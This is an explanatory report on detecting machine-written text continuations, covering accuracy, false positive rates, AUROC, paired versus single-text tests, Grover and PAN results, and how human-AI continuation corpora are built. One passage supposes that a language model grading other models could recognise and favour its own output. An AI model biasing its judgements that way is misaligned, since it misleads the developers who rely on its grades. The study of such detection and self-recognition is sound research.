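# Distinguishing human from LLM-generated continuations: the task, its metrics and why accuracy alone can mislead

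## The task and the terms needed to follow it

In the task of distinguishing human from machine continuations, a judge tries to tell a person's writing from that of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher cuts a human-written passage in two and has a language model write its own version of the second half. The judge then decides which version the person wrote. Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of the judge's decisions that are correct.

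The *prompt* is the human-written opening passage. A request such as "continue this text" is an *instruction* in this report, though in everyday use it would also be called a prompt. A *continuation* is the text that follows the prompt, whether the original author or a model wrote it. The *generator* is the model that writes the machine continuation. The *judge*, or detector, can be a human reader, a statistical program or another language model.

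### One pair

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) includes a shortened example from an open collection of such pairs. The prompt is the first 500 words of the transcript of a podcast about design. It starts "Hello and welcome to the future of your ex podcast", where "your ex" is presumably a transcription software error for "UX" (user experience). The speaker recalls a conversation about synthetic realities and about using generative design and AI. The prompt then ends, and there are two candidates for the next 500 words.

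Continuation A begins "In the circles of performers and educators alike" and then describes raw data and algorithms becoming "stories, movements, and vibrant hues". Continuation B begins "There's a lot of dancers very interested in getting good at this" and eventually turns to digital art and design.

The speaker said B, and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote A. Many readers would get this one right, since B rambles the way speech does and few people say "vibrant hues" when speaking. But the subject matter helps very little, because both texts continue the same 500 words and so both mention performers and move towards technology. The design is useful because it holds topic and genre roughly constant, so the judge has to rely on the style of the writing and on how well it follows from what came before.

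Abbas showed the judge the prompt and both continuations, in random order, and asked for a single letter, A or B. This is a *paired test*. In a *single-text test*, the judge sees one text and must decide whether a human or a machine wrote it.

### How a language model continues a text

A language model, in the technical sense, is a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one word at random in proportion to those numbers. Suppose it draws "all". It adds "all" to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities, in which "the" now has 0.77 and "your" 0.17. It draws again,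 adds the result, and carries on. The chance of getting "all the" in two steps is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the procedure is the same.)

To write a 500-word continuation, the generator repeats this loop several hundred times. Because each draw is random, the same generator given the same prompt will usually write something different on a second run, so the machine-written half of a pair is one sample from many possible continuations. Each step is meant to produce a plausible next word. The generator is not given the speaker's actual next 500 words, nor is it expected to reproduce them.

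Language models are trained in stages, and the stage at which training stops matters for this task. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model trained only in this way is a *base model*. Developers can then train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, which turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*. Companies don't disclose the details, but *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* (Reinhart, 2025) describes the usual process as setting the model tasks, rating its output, and using the ratings to adjust it. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish two later stages, one that fits the model to human preferences and one that trains it to reason through problems. Here, "instruction-tuned" includes models that have been through those stages as well. The models that most people use in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are all instruction-tuned.

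A base model given 500 words of a podcast continues the text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) found that instruction-tuned models given only a passage tended to treat it as a task, answering questions that occurred in it, summarising it or rating it. The researchers therefore added an instruction that began "Please continue the text in the same manner and style", in which they also asked for at least five thousand words and said that the facts did not have to be right. An instruction-tuned model's continuation thus depends on both the prompt and the wording of the instruction, whereas a base model's can depend on the prompt alone.

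### Why people run the test

People often want to know whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In May 2026 a writer was accused of using AI to write a story that went on to win the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) recounts that *Granta*, the literary magazine that had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked. The writer was cleared of misconduct. Teachers and moderators face the same question less publicly. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) lists academic integrity, misinformation and spam among the concerns, and adds that an accusation of using AI can have serious consequences, especially if the detection is flawed. An editor with a doubtful story has no alternative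 continuation to compare it with. A test on prepared texts, where the right answers are known, can give the editor some idea of how far to trust the judge.

Other researchers use the human continuation as a standard for judging a model's prose, measuring how far the model's continuation differs from what the author wrote next. Milička and colleagues note that detection systems exploit differences in style, while their own study uses them to evaluate the model's writing. They place each continuation on several scales of style, such as narrative to non-narrative, and measure the gap between the human and machine versions. The second half of a human text also rarely matches the first exactly in style, so they scale the model's gap by the variability of that difference. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, built pairs of human and model texts for much the same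 purpose, and write that they do not mean to propose another detector or to police students' writing.

A judge's accuracy can also serve this purpose, but the interpretation is reversed. Someone who wants a generator to write like a person wants a capable judge to do no better than guess, because the generator's text is then indistinguishable from a person's, at least to that judge. The same result would make the judge useless to the editor.

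Other work focuses on the judge more than the text, testing whether language models can recognise machine writing, and in particular their own. Desai and colleagues test the general ability by giving a model one document and asking whether a human or an AI wrote it. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) describes a narrower test of self-recognition, in which a model continues the start of a human text and then has to tell its own continuation from the true one or from another model's. The model sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, so that a tendency to favour whichever text comes first is not mistaken for recognition. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task of this type in a wider set of tests of models' awareness of themselves and their situation.

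In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) give several reasons to care whether a model can recognise its own writing. One is accountability. They argue that a model cannot be responsible for output it does not recognise as its own. That seems debatable, since an ordinary log would show what the model produced whether or not the model recognised it. A more concrete concern is that developers now routinely use language models to grade the answers of other language models, and a grader that can recognise its own work could favour it.

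### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Some judges only name a choice, as in the podcast example. Others give each text a number, the *score*. A higher score here means the text looks more machine-written. Someone must then choose a *threshold*, the score above which the judge calls a text machine-written.

Detection scores can measure different things. Desai and colleagues ask a model to estimate what share of a text AI produced, from 0 to 1, and count the text as AI-generated if the estimate is 0.5 or higher. In PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, a competition in which teams submit detection software for a common test, the score is the program's confidence that a machine wrote the text. A score above 0.5 means the text is probably machine-written, and a score below 0.5 means it is probably human-written. Exactly 0.5 means undecided, which the organisers prefer to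 a wrong answer. In both cases 0.5 is a convention, and whoever runs a test can choose another threshold, which changes some of the decisions but not the scores.

Classifying a single text has four possible outcomes. They are named as in medical testing, where "positive" means that the test detected its target. Here the target is machine writing.

- A *true positive* is a machine text that the judge calls machine-written.
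- A *false negative* is a machine text that the judge calls human, in other words a miss.
- A *false positive* is a human text that the judge calls machine-written, in other words a false accusation.
- A *true negative* is a human text that the judge calls human.

Take 20 invented texts, ten by people and ten by a generator, and a judge with its threshold at 0.5.

| Who wrote the texts | Scores from the judge | Called machine-written | Called human |
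|---|---|---|---|
| Generator (10 texts) | 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.44, 0.31 | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| People (10 texts) | 0.63, 0.47, 0.42, 0.35, 0.28, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06, 0.03 | 1 false positive | 9 true negatives |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of machine texts that the judge calls machine-written:

TPR = true positives / all machine texts = 8 / 10 = 80%

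The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of human texts that the judge wrongly calls machine-written:

FPR = false positives / all human texts = 1 / 10 = 10%

The bottom of that second fraction is easy to get wrong. It is the ten human texts, and has nothing to do with the nine texts that the judge flagged. *Accuracy* takes in both rows of the table:

Accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all texts = (8 + 9) / 20 = 85%

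Raising the threshold to 0.7 means the person whose text scored 0.63 is no longer falsely accused, so the FPR drops to zero. But the machine texts at 0.66 and 0.58 are now missed, so the TPR falls to 60% and accuracy to 16 out of 20, or 80%. Whether this makes the judge better or worse depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Desai and colleagues hold that when a teacher grades essays or a jury awards a prize, falsely accusing a human writer is far worse than missing a machine text. A researcher comparing prose styles has no such reason to consider one error worse than the other.

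### The usual case for accuracy

Researchers in some fields distrust accuracy, usually because it can mislead when classes are unequal in size. Bai and colleagues, for example, collected 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models, and asked each model whether it had written each text. The correct answer is "no" nine times in ten, so a model that always answers "no" scores 90%.

Equal classes remove this problem, and the pairs have equal classes because every prompt comes with one human and one machine continuation. Abbas argues that accuracy is an "intuitive and meaningful metric" with a 50/50 split because a random classifier scores 50%, which gives a clear point of comparison.

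The arithmetic supports this, and it covers lopsided guessing as well as coin-flipping. When the classes are equal, accuracy is the plain average of the judge's success on each:

Accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2

For the 20 texts above, this gives (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, as before. Suppose a judge ignores the text and labels a fixed share *p* of all texts machine-written. On average, it will flag that share of both the machine and the human texts, so TPR and FPR both equal *p*. Accuracy is then (*p* + 1 − *p*) / 2, which is one half for any *p*. This includes a judge that labels every text machine-written and one that labels every text human-written. In a paired test, a judge that always answers "A" will also be right about half the time, because the order is random.

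Accuracy is also practical because it requires only decisions, so we can use it to compare a human reader, or a chatbot that answers with one letter and no score, with a program that gives scores. Unlike most of the alternatives, it is a single number that people can understand without training in statistics, such as "right 85 times in 100, where guessing gets 50".

Further tests are needed to establish whether accuracy alone is enough when a false accusation does more harm than a miss, and when machine text makes up much less than half of what the judge reads. It is also unclear how well accuracy on one set of pairs predicts accuracy on other writers, other kinds of text and newer generators.

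## Picking one of two texts or judging one text alone

A judge's accuracy depends on whether it sees texts one at a time or in pairs. In the earlier example of 20 invented texts, the judge classified 17 correctly, or 85%, with the threshold at 0.5, and no other threshold does better. Suppose the judge instead sees one machine text and one human text together, and names the one with the higher score as the machine's. Ten texts of each kind make 100 possible pairs, and the machine text has the higher score in 93 of them. The judge's accuracy is now 93%, although the scores haven't changed.

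Each of the seven failures involves one of three low-scoring machine texts. The one at 0.58 scores below the human text at 0.63, the one at 0.44 scores below two human texts, and the one at 0.31 scores below four.

### Why pairs are easier

A paired test needs no threshold, because the judge only has to score the machine text higher than the human one. The human text that scored 0.63 was wrongly labeled machine-written when the judge saw it alone, but seven of the ten machine texts score higher, so the judge would be right if it were paired with any of those seven. A judge could even score every text above 0.5, and so mislabel every human text seen alone, and still get most pairs right.

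The judge also knows that a human wrote exactly one of the two texts, so evidence that a human wrote one is also evidence that a machine wrote the other.

The extra eight points come from differences in score that a threshold discards. Suppose a judge only labels each text "machine" or "human", and tosses a coin when both texts in a pair get the same label. With the 20 texts, 72 of the 100 pairs have both texts labelled correctly, and the judge gets those right. It gets two pairs wrong, and the other 26 are ties, of which it wins half. The total is 72 + 13 = 85, which equals the single-text accuracy. The same algebra works for any TPR and FPR.

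A shared prompt can widen the gap further, by an amount that depends on the judge.

### Each paired error counts twice

When a judge picks the machine continuation as the human one, it both misses a machine text and mislabels a human text as machine-generated. A judge that gets 850 of 1,000 pairs right therefore makes 150 errors of each kind. These results could be reported as a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%, but the two rates add nothing to the accuracy figure because the format forces both kinds of error to be equally common. They also don't predict how often the judge would mislabel a human text it read alone, which depends on a threshold that the paired test doesn't set.

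"Balanced classes" also means something different in a paired test. In a single-text test, the researcher chooses how many human and machine texts to include. A pair always contains one of each, so the researcher can balance only whether the human text is A or B. The 50/50 split in a paired test like the one Abbas ran is between those two positions. It comes from shuffling the order and has nothing to do with how common machine text is.

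### Paired accuracy as an area

The 93% is also called the *AUROC*, or ROC-AUC in many papers, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text.

The curve starts with the threshold above every score, where the judge flags nothing and both rates are zero. As the threshold drops, each machine text it passes raises the TPR by a tenth and moves the curve up a step. Each human text it passes raises the FPR by a tenth and moves the curve a step to the right, which adds a column a tenth wide to the area underneath. The column's height is the current TPR, which is the share of machine texts that score higher than that human text. The height is 0.7 for the human text at 0.63, 0.8 for the one at 0.47, 0.9 for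 those at 0.42 and 0.35, and 1 for the remaining six.

AUROC = (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 0.93

Each height is also the share of pairs that the judge would get right with that human text in them, so the average height is the share it gets right over all pairs. For a large population of texts the sum becomes an integral, but the reasoning is the same:

AUROC = P(M > H) + ½ P(M = H)

Here P means probability, M is the score of a randomly chosen machine text and H is the score of a randomly chosen human text. The second term gives half credit for ties, as a coin toss would on average.

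A researcher who has single-text scores can therefore calculate the accuracy over random pairs without running a paired test. But AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold, and much of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that would wrongly flag a large share of human writers.

### When both texts continue the same prompt

The equality holds for random pairs, in which a machine-written recipe might meet a human-written press release. In a continuation test both texts follow the same prompt, and paired accuracy can then differ from AUROC. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to formal prose, whoever wrote it:

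| Invented prompt | Score of human continuation | Score of machine continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Recipe | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Podcast | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The machine continuation scores higher for every prompt, so paired accuracy is 100%. Pairing every machine text with every human text, across prompts, gives nine pairs, and the judge ranks only six correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67. For example, it wrongly scores the human press release above the machine recipe. When the judge sees one text at a time, no threshold classifies more than four of the six correctly. Comparing texts from the same prompt removes the effect of genre, which is useful for studying style but overstates how well the judge will do when it later has to classify press releases and podcasts one at a time.

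### Converting one accuracy into the other

We can estimate how large the gap between the formats should be if we assume that the scores of human and machine texts follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and that machine texts have the higher average. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Let Φ(*z*), the normal cumulative probability, be the chance that a value from a normal distribution falls below the point *z* standard deviations above its average, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

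With equal classes, the best threshold lies halfway between the averages, at a distance of *d*/2 from each. A text of either kind falls on the correct side with probability Φ(*d*/2), so:

Single-text accuracy = Φ(*d*/2)

In a pair, the judge is right when the machine score minus the human score is above zero. On average that difference is *d*. For random pairs its variance is the sum of the two variances, which makes its standard deviation √2 instead of 1. So:

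Paired accuracy = Φ(*d*/√2)

A *d* of 1 gives 69% accuracy on single texts and 76% on pairs, and a *d* of 2 gives 84% and 92%. The 20 invented texts fit this pattern well, since 85% on single texts converts to 93% on pairs. A paired accuracy of 95% converts to about 88% on single texts.

For pairs that share a prompt, the formula must also include ρ, the correlation between the two scores in a pair. It is 0 if the scores are unrelated and approaches 1 if they rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. Paired accuracy becomes Φ(*d*/√(2(1 − ρ))). With *d* = 1, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.5 raises paired accuracy from 76% to 84%, while single-text accuracy stays at 69%.

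The raw scores don't have to be normally distributed, as long as some rescaling that preserves their order would make both distributions normal. Such a rescaling changes neither accuracy at picking one of two texts nor accuracy at judging one alone, provided the threshold moves too. The assumptions that the two distributions have equal spread and that the threshold is the best one matter more.

### A check against the Grover experiment

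*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) reports accuracy in both formats for the same judges. Its generators are tiny by current standards, so the accuracies are only of historical interest, but they are still a good test of the conversion rule.

Grover is a model that writes a news article from its metadata: the headline, date, authors and website. In the paired test, a judge received two articles with the same metadata, one real and one by Grover, and was correct if it gave Grover's article the higher probability of being machine-written. The judges were programs trained on 10,000 labelled articles and tested on 8,000 others. Some were versions of Grover. Others used GPT-2 or BERT, two language models of the time, or FastText, a simple classifier that works from words and short phrases.

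These are the results against the largest Grover generator, with the conversion rule applied to each single-text accuracy on the assumption of random pairs:

| Judge | Single-text accuracy | Paired accuracy from the rule | Measured paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 91.6% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Grover-Large | 79.5% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| Grover-Base | 71.3% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-2, larger version | 70.1% | 77.2% | 79.1% |
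| BERT-Large | 68.0% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, smaller version | 67.7% | 74.2% | 72.9% |
| BERT-Base | 67.2% | 73.6% | 84.7% |
| FastText | 63.8% | 69.1% | 73.0% |

The rule comes within about two points of the measured figure for six of the eight judges, and within four for FastText. It assumes an ideal threshold and still accounts for most of the gap between the two tests. Most of these judges would therefore have done better on pairs even with perfect calibration, that is, even if their probabilities had matched how often they were right. Zellers and colleagues suggest that the paired test was easier because the models had difficulty calibrating their predictions, which may be part of the reason.

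BERT-Base is the exception. It scored 11 points above what the rule gives, far too large a gap to be sampling error in a test of this size. It also exceeded the rule against the two smaller generators, scoring 90.9% where the rule gives 83% and 96.6% where it gives 90%.

A badly placed threshold could explain the gap between BERT-Base's 84.7% accuracy on pairs and its 67.2% accuracy on single texts. If the paired accuracy reflects how well BERT-Base separates the two kinds of text, the best threshold would give about 77% on single texts. Accuracy would fall to 67.2% if the threshold were about one standard deviation from the best position, and BERT-Base would then be right about 96% of the time on one kind of text and 38% on the other. That would be a large error for a model trained on equal numbers of both.

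The shared metadata could also explain the gap. If BERT-Base's scores varied a lot with the topic or the website, that variation would lower its accuracy on single articles but cancel out in pairs. With an ideal threshold, a correlation of about 0.62 between the two scores in a pair would produce the measured figures. A misplaced threshold and the shared metadata could also both contribute, or the two sets of scores could have unequal spreads. Zellers and colleagues evaluated both formats by accuracy, which can't distinguish between these explanations. The single-text TPR and FPR would have helped, since a misplaced threshold makes one kind of error much more common than the other.

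The format also changes how the judges rank. BERT-Base is seventh of the eight judges on single texts, behind BERT-Large, but third on pairs, ahead of it.

### PAN 2024: a guaranteed pair

The PAN competition has used both formats with more recent models. Its "Voight-Kampff" task began in 2024 as the successor to a series on verifying authorship, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), and takes its name from the machine in *Blade Runner* that tells humans from replicants. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, set out seven versions of the problem, from easiest to hardest. In each version the judge knows which combinations are possible:

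1. One human text and one machine text.
2. One human and one machine text, or two texts by the same person.
3. One human and one machine text, or two machine texts.
4. One human and one machine text, two texts by the same person, or two machine texts.
5. One human and one machine text, two texts by the same person, or two texts by different people.
6. One human and one machine text, two texts by the same person, two texts by different people, or two machine texts.
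7. A single text, by a person or a machine.

Knowing which text scores higher is enough only in version 1, where one text comes from a person and the other from a machine. If both texts may come from people, or both from machines, the judge needs a threshold to decide whether the difference between their scores is big enough to matter.

The organisers started with version 1 to test whether detection was feasible under the easiest conditions. They evaluated 43 systems, 30 from competing teams and 13 baselines of their own. The human texts were mostly American news articles from 2021, and language models wrote the machine versions from summaries, so these were not continuations. Although the test was paired, most of the teams' systems scored each text separately and then compared the two scores.

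The 70 test variants included some with deliberately altered texts. The ranking used the mean of five measures, with a deduction for systems whose results varied a lot between variants. The winning system, by Tavan and Najafi, scored 0.924 overall and 0.995 on the main collection of news articles. It combined an existing detector, Binoculars, with two language models that the team had trained further for detection.

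One of the five measures was AUROC, calculated over pairs of texts. Systems gave each pair one score, and a score above 0.5 meant that the text on the right was human. The AUROC was therefore the chance that a pair with the human text on the right outscored a pair with it on the left, rather than the chance that a machine text outscored a human one. For a judge that subtracts one text's score from the other's, the normal model gives an AUROC of Φ(*d*) over random pairs. With *d* = 1, the same judge would have an accuracy of 69% on single texts and 76% on pairs, and an AUROC of 0.84 over pairs.

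Short texts caused the most trouble. When the organisers cut the texts to 35 words, every system struggled and three failed to run. Many systems also had difficulty with pairs that included a machine text in German, and short German texts were harder still. Replacing 15% of the characters with Unicode lookalikes, which look the same to a reader but have different computer codes, also made detection harder. This worked better when only the machine text had the replacements than when both texts did.

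In one variant, the organisers shuffled the pairs so that the human and machine texts were about different news stories. This change alone barely made the task harder, which suggests that a shared topic had little effect on most systems' scores. But every text was still a news article, so the result is weaker evidence about pairs that mix press releases with podcasts.

One baseline, a rule that compared only the lengths of the two texts, scored 0.604, higher than 18 of the other 42 systems. Ten of those 18 were competition entries, and some of the others were published detection methods such as DetectGPT. The length rule ranked that high partly because it was equally mediocre on all the test data, while many real detectors did well on ordinary news and badly on altered texts. On the main collection it beat only seven systems. Even though the organisers had cut the texts in each pair to roughly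 the same number of words, length alone gave the right answer about 60% of the time, so a paired accuracy of 60% may not reflect any ability to recognise machine prose.

### PAN 2025 and 2026: one text at a time

For 2025 the organisers went straight to version 7, in which detectors judge one text alone. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* that the pairs had been "of little challenge" and that single texts were closer to how people use detectors. The new test combined news with essays and 19th-century fiction, and many of the machine texts came from models instructed to imitate a particular style.

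PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) required software to process each text independently of the others in the file. Otherwise, a system that knew the proportion of machine texts could sort the whole file by score and flag that proportion from the top. This would give it a well-placed threshold that an editor with only one story could not find the same way.

The best detector from the 24 teams had a mean score of 0.989, with an FPR of 0.6% and a miss rate of 1.8%. The runner-up scored 0.929, and 16 teams ranked below a baseline that uses word and short-phrase frequencies and scored 0.922. The winning score was higher than in 2024 despite the harder format, but the texts and scoring had also changed, so comparing the two years doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

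The single-text results also include the rate at which each detector wrongly flags human texts, which a paired test cannot provide. The detectors in third and fourth place had nearly the same mean score, 0.928 and 0.925, but the third-placed one wrongly flagged 0.5% of human texts, or one in 200, and the fourth-placed one flagged 8.2%, or about one in 12. For an editor, that is probably the most important difference between them.

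The entry in 21st place is a more extreme case. It had an FPR of 100% and missed no machine texts, so it must have labeled every text machine-written. Yet its AUROC was 0.864, which means it ranked about 86% of random human-machine pairs correctly. It would have looked like a decent detector in a paired test, but as submitted it was useless for single texts. A better threshold might have fixed that.

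False accusations can also depend on the kind of text. Among 22 human texts in one part of the 2025 test, Bevendorff and colleagues found two that were difficult for most systems: an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to large language models. A judge that tends to label treaty language as machine-written might still do well on a pair in which both texts sound like treaties.

PAN kept the single-text format for 2026. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a system that finished seventh with a mean score of 0.887, including an AUROC of 0.891 and 0.853 on C@1, a version of accuracy that allows a system to leave cases undecided. The same system scored 0.979 on the 2025 test set, so the new texts were considerably harder, at least for this detector. Condrey had avoided features tied to one generator or genre because such features had failed on unfamiliar texts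 in another PAN task.

### Choosing between the formats

Anyone who wants to use a judge on individual texts should test it on individual texts. The editor, teachers and moderators all need the FPR, which only the single-text format can measure. An editor who also has earlier work by the same writer is closer to version 2, where the question is whether one person wrote both texts, but still has no guarantee that one of the texts is a machine's.

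Pairs with a shared prompt are better for comparing a generator's prose with human prose, because this controls for topic and genre. They are also better for comparing two generators, as long as both continue the same prompts and the same judge evaluates both.

When texts are paired at random, a paired test gives higher accuracy than judging the same texts one at a time, but about equally strong evidence. If *d* = 1, the judge will make about 76 correct decisions in 100 random pairs, which is 5.2 standard errors above guessing (a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation). Judging the same 200 texts one at a time gives about 138 correct decisions, or 5.4 standard errors above guessing. The paired test has a higher percentage correct but half as many decisions, and the two effects roughly cancel. A paired test is more sensitive only if the texts in a pair have something in common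 that affects both scores, which is the reason to use a shared prompt.

If a judge scores each text separately, the same scores can be used to calculate single-text accuracy, AUROC and accuracy on matched pairs, so there is little reason to report only the most flattering of the three. A chatbot that reads both continuations together and answers "A" or "B" gives no separate scores, so the conversion rule provides only a rough estimate, and measuring how well the chatbot judges one text alone requires a second test.

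## Building the pairs of human and machine continuations

Whichever format a researcher chooses, the human and machine texts should differ in who wrote them and in as little else as possible. Collecting, cutting and cleaning texts can all introduce differences unrelated to authorship, and a judge that uses them will score well without recognising machine prose. A *giveaway* is a feature that separates the two classes only because of how the dataset was built.

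### The Human-AI Parallel English corpus

Reinhart and colleagues built a large open collection of continuations, the Human-AI Parallel English corpus (HAP-E), in five steps:

1. They gathered 12,000 English texts, 2,000 in each of six genres.
2. They took roughly the first 1,000 words of each text, without crossing a section or chapter boundary.
3. They split those words into two chunks of about 500, at the end of a sentence.
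4. They gave the first chunk to six models: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned one.
5. They deleted outputs shorter than 100 words and kept a text only if all six models had produced a usable continuation.

This left 8,290 texts, each with a prompt, the human continuation and six machine continuations.

Because of step 2, every prompt is the opening of something. Podcast hosts greet their listeners there and papers set out their background, so a judge's results may not carry over to the middle of a document. Step 5 probably matters more, since it removed 31% of the texts, and far more in some genres than in others:

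| Genre | Source | Texts left of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | Podcast transcripts | 1,721 (86%) |
| Blogs | Posts from blogger.com | 1,526 (76%) |
| Fiction | Out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg | 1,395 (70%) |
| News | Online articles from US news organisations | 1,322 (66%) |
| Academic | Open-access papers from Elsevier | 1,227 (61%) |
| TV and film | Two collections of scripts | 1,099 (55%) |

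Reinhart explains that models sometimes refused to continue a text because it was violent or sexually explicit, and sometimes wrote very little. Refusals may explain many of the missing scripts, but very short outputs are a likelier cause of the 773 missing academic papers. The remaining texts are milder than the original 12,000 and include a larger share of podcasts, so an average accuracy over all of HAP-E gives podcasts more weight than scripts.

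Requiring all six models to answer increases the number of texts lost. If the models had failed independently and at the same rate, a 6% failure rate for each would have removed 31% of the texts, and a seventh model would have removed about 500 more. The rule ensures that every comparison between models uses the same prompts, but this doesn't help someone who only wants to test a judge against GPT-4o. They lose texts that GPT-4o continued successfully if a Llama model failed on them.

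In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) describe a corpus that handles failures differently, leaving out only the text of the model that refused. AI Brown is the English collection behind their benchmark of stylistic variation. They took 500 samples of British English, used the first 500 words of each as the prompt, and kept the remaining 1,500 or so as the human continuation. Thirteen models from five companies, ranging from an old base model, davinci-002, to GPT-4.5, generated the machine continuations. The researchers published each model's refusal rate, which was between 0% and 1.6% with a short instruction or none. They also kept outputs in which a model replaced the requested continuation with a "safer" story, because they regarded this as part of how the model writes.

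### Memorised books and machine-assisted authors

Old human text is useful because no language model helped to write it. But the fiction in HAP-E typically dates from before the 1930s, and books on Project Gutenberg are free to copy, so they are very likely to be in the training data of most language models. A model acting as the judge may then pick the true continuation of a famous novel from memory. Its high accuracy on that novel would be real, but it would be weak evidence of how well the model would do on an unpublished story.

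Memorisation can also lead a judge to mistake human writing for machine writing. Binoculars and similar detectors score a text by how predictable it is to a language model, on the assumption that human writing is less predictable than machine writing. A passage the model has memorised is very predictable, so such a detector will tend to label a classic as machine-written. The Maastricht Treaty excerpt that was difficult for most systems at PAN 2025 may be an example, though treaties contain so many set phrases that the excerpt might be predictable even to a model that had never seen it.

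A generator could also recite the original from memory. Milička and colleagues found no exact copies of the source among their continuations and concluded that models don't memorise texts verbatim. That conclusion seems too strong, because their check covers only the generators and texts they used. It also can't rule out that a judge would recognise the original, since recognising a passage is easier than reciting it.

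Recent text is less likely to be in a model's training data, but a model may have helped to write it. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) cites an estimate that authors used a language model to help write 13.5% of the 2024 papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Suppose a judge flags 90% of machine texts and 1% of human ones, and that 13.5% of the texts labeled human are machine-written. The judge will flag 0.135 × 90% + 0.865 × 1%, or 13%, of the "human" texts. Its FPR will appear to be 13% instead of 1%, and its measured accuracy will drop from 94.5% to 88.5% because of the mislabeled texts. The real effect should be smaller, since a paper written with some help still contains a lot of human wording.

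The safest human texts are therefore obscure ones from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, or new ones that somebody can confirm a person wrote. The samples used to create AI Brown come from a corpus that Milička and colleagues chose partly because it predates 2021. To check for memorisation, a researcher can compare the judge's accuracy on famous and little-known works of the same kind and period, or ask the judge to continue the prompt and see whether it produces the original.

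The period of the source text matters because style also changes with time. If GPT-4o continues a Victorian novel in slightly modern English, the judge can identify the human continuation by choosing the more old-fashioned one, a method that doesn't help with a short story written this year.

### The generator and its instruction

Base models are usually harder to tell from people by style than instruction-tuned models are. Reinhart and colleagues counted present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". GPT-4o used these at more than five times the human rate, and the instruction-tuned Llama models at more than twice. The two Llama base models were within 6% of the human rate. Formatting follows a similar pattern. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on only punctuation, markup and similar surface features,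 and compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. With whitespace removed, the average AUROC was 0.77 for the base versions and 0.92 for the tuned ones. Tuning made no difference for Llama 2, the oldest of the five.

This makes a base model a more demanding test of a judge's sense of style, though an instruction-tuned model is a more realistic one because it is what most people use. Base models also have their own faults. In HAP-E, Llama 3 8B used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, one of its largest differences in vocabulary from human writers, mostly because it repeated the name 308 times in a single text.

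The wording of the instruction can add or remove clues to which continuation is the machine's. The HAP-E instruction specifies the same "style, tone, and diction" and exactly 500 words, and adds that the text "does not necessarily end" there. Without that note, a model might round off the story or sum up the argument. The human continuation stops wherever the researchers' 1,000-word excerpt ends, so a neat ending would help identify the machine's text.

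Milička and colleagues tested a bigger change of instruction on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one version, they gave it the long set of standing instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, followed by the passage and a request to continue it. Refusals rose from 0% to 7%, and the style changed so much that the texts were closer to those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to those GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote with the short instruction. When the request came before the passage instead of after it, the model produced about half as much text as intended and often refused. Descriptions of a test should therefore include the exact instruction as well as the model's name.

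### Temperature and top-p

Whoever runs a generator can adjust the probabilities it uses to pick each word. *Temperature* (*T*) raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Setting *T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely words, and as *T* approaches zero the model always picks the top one. Higher temperatures give unlikely words a better chance. *Top-p* sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

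These settings have the following effect on the textbook example "So long and thanks for", where the model's own probabilities are in the first row:

| Setting | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| *T* = 0.5 | 58% | 33% | 7% | 2% |
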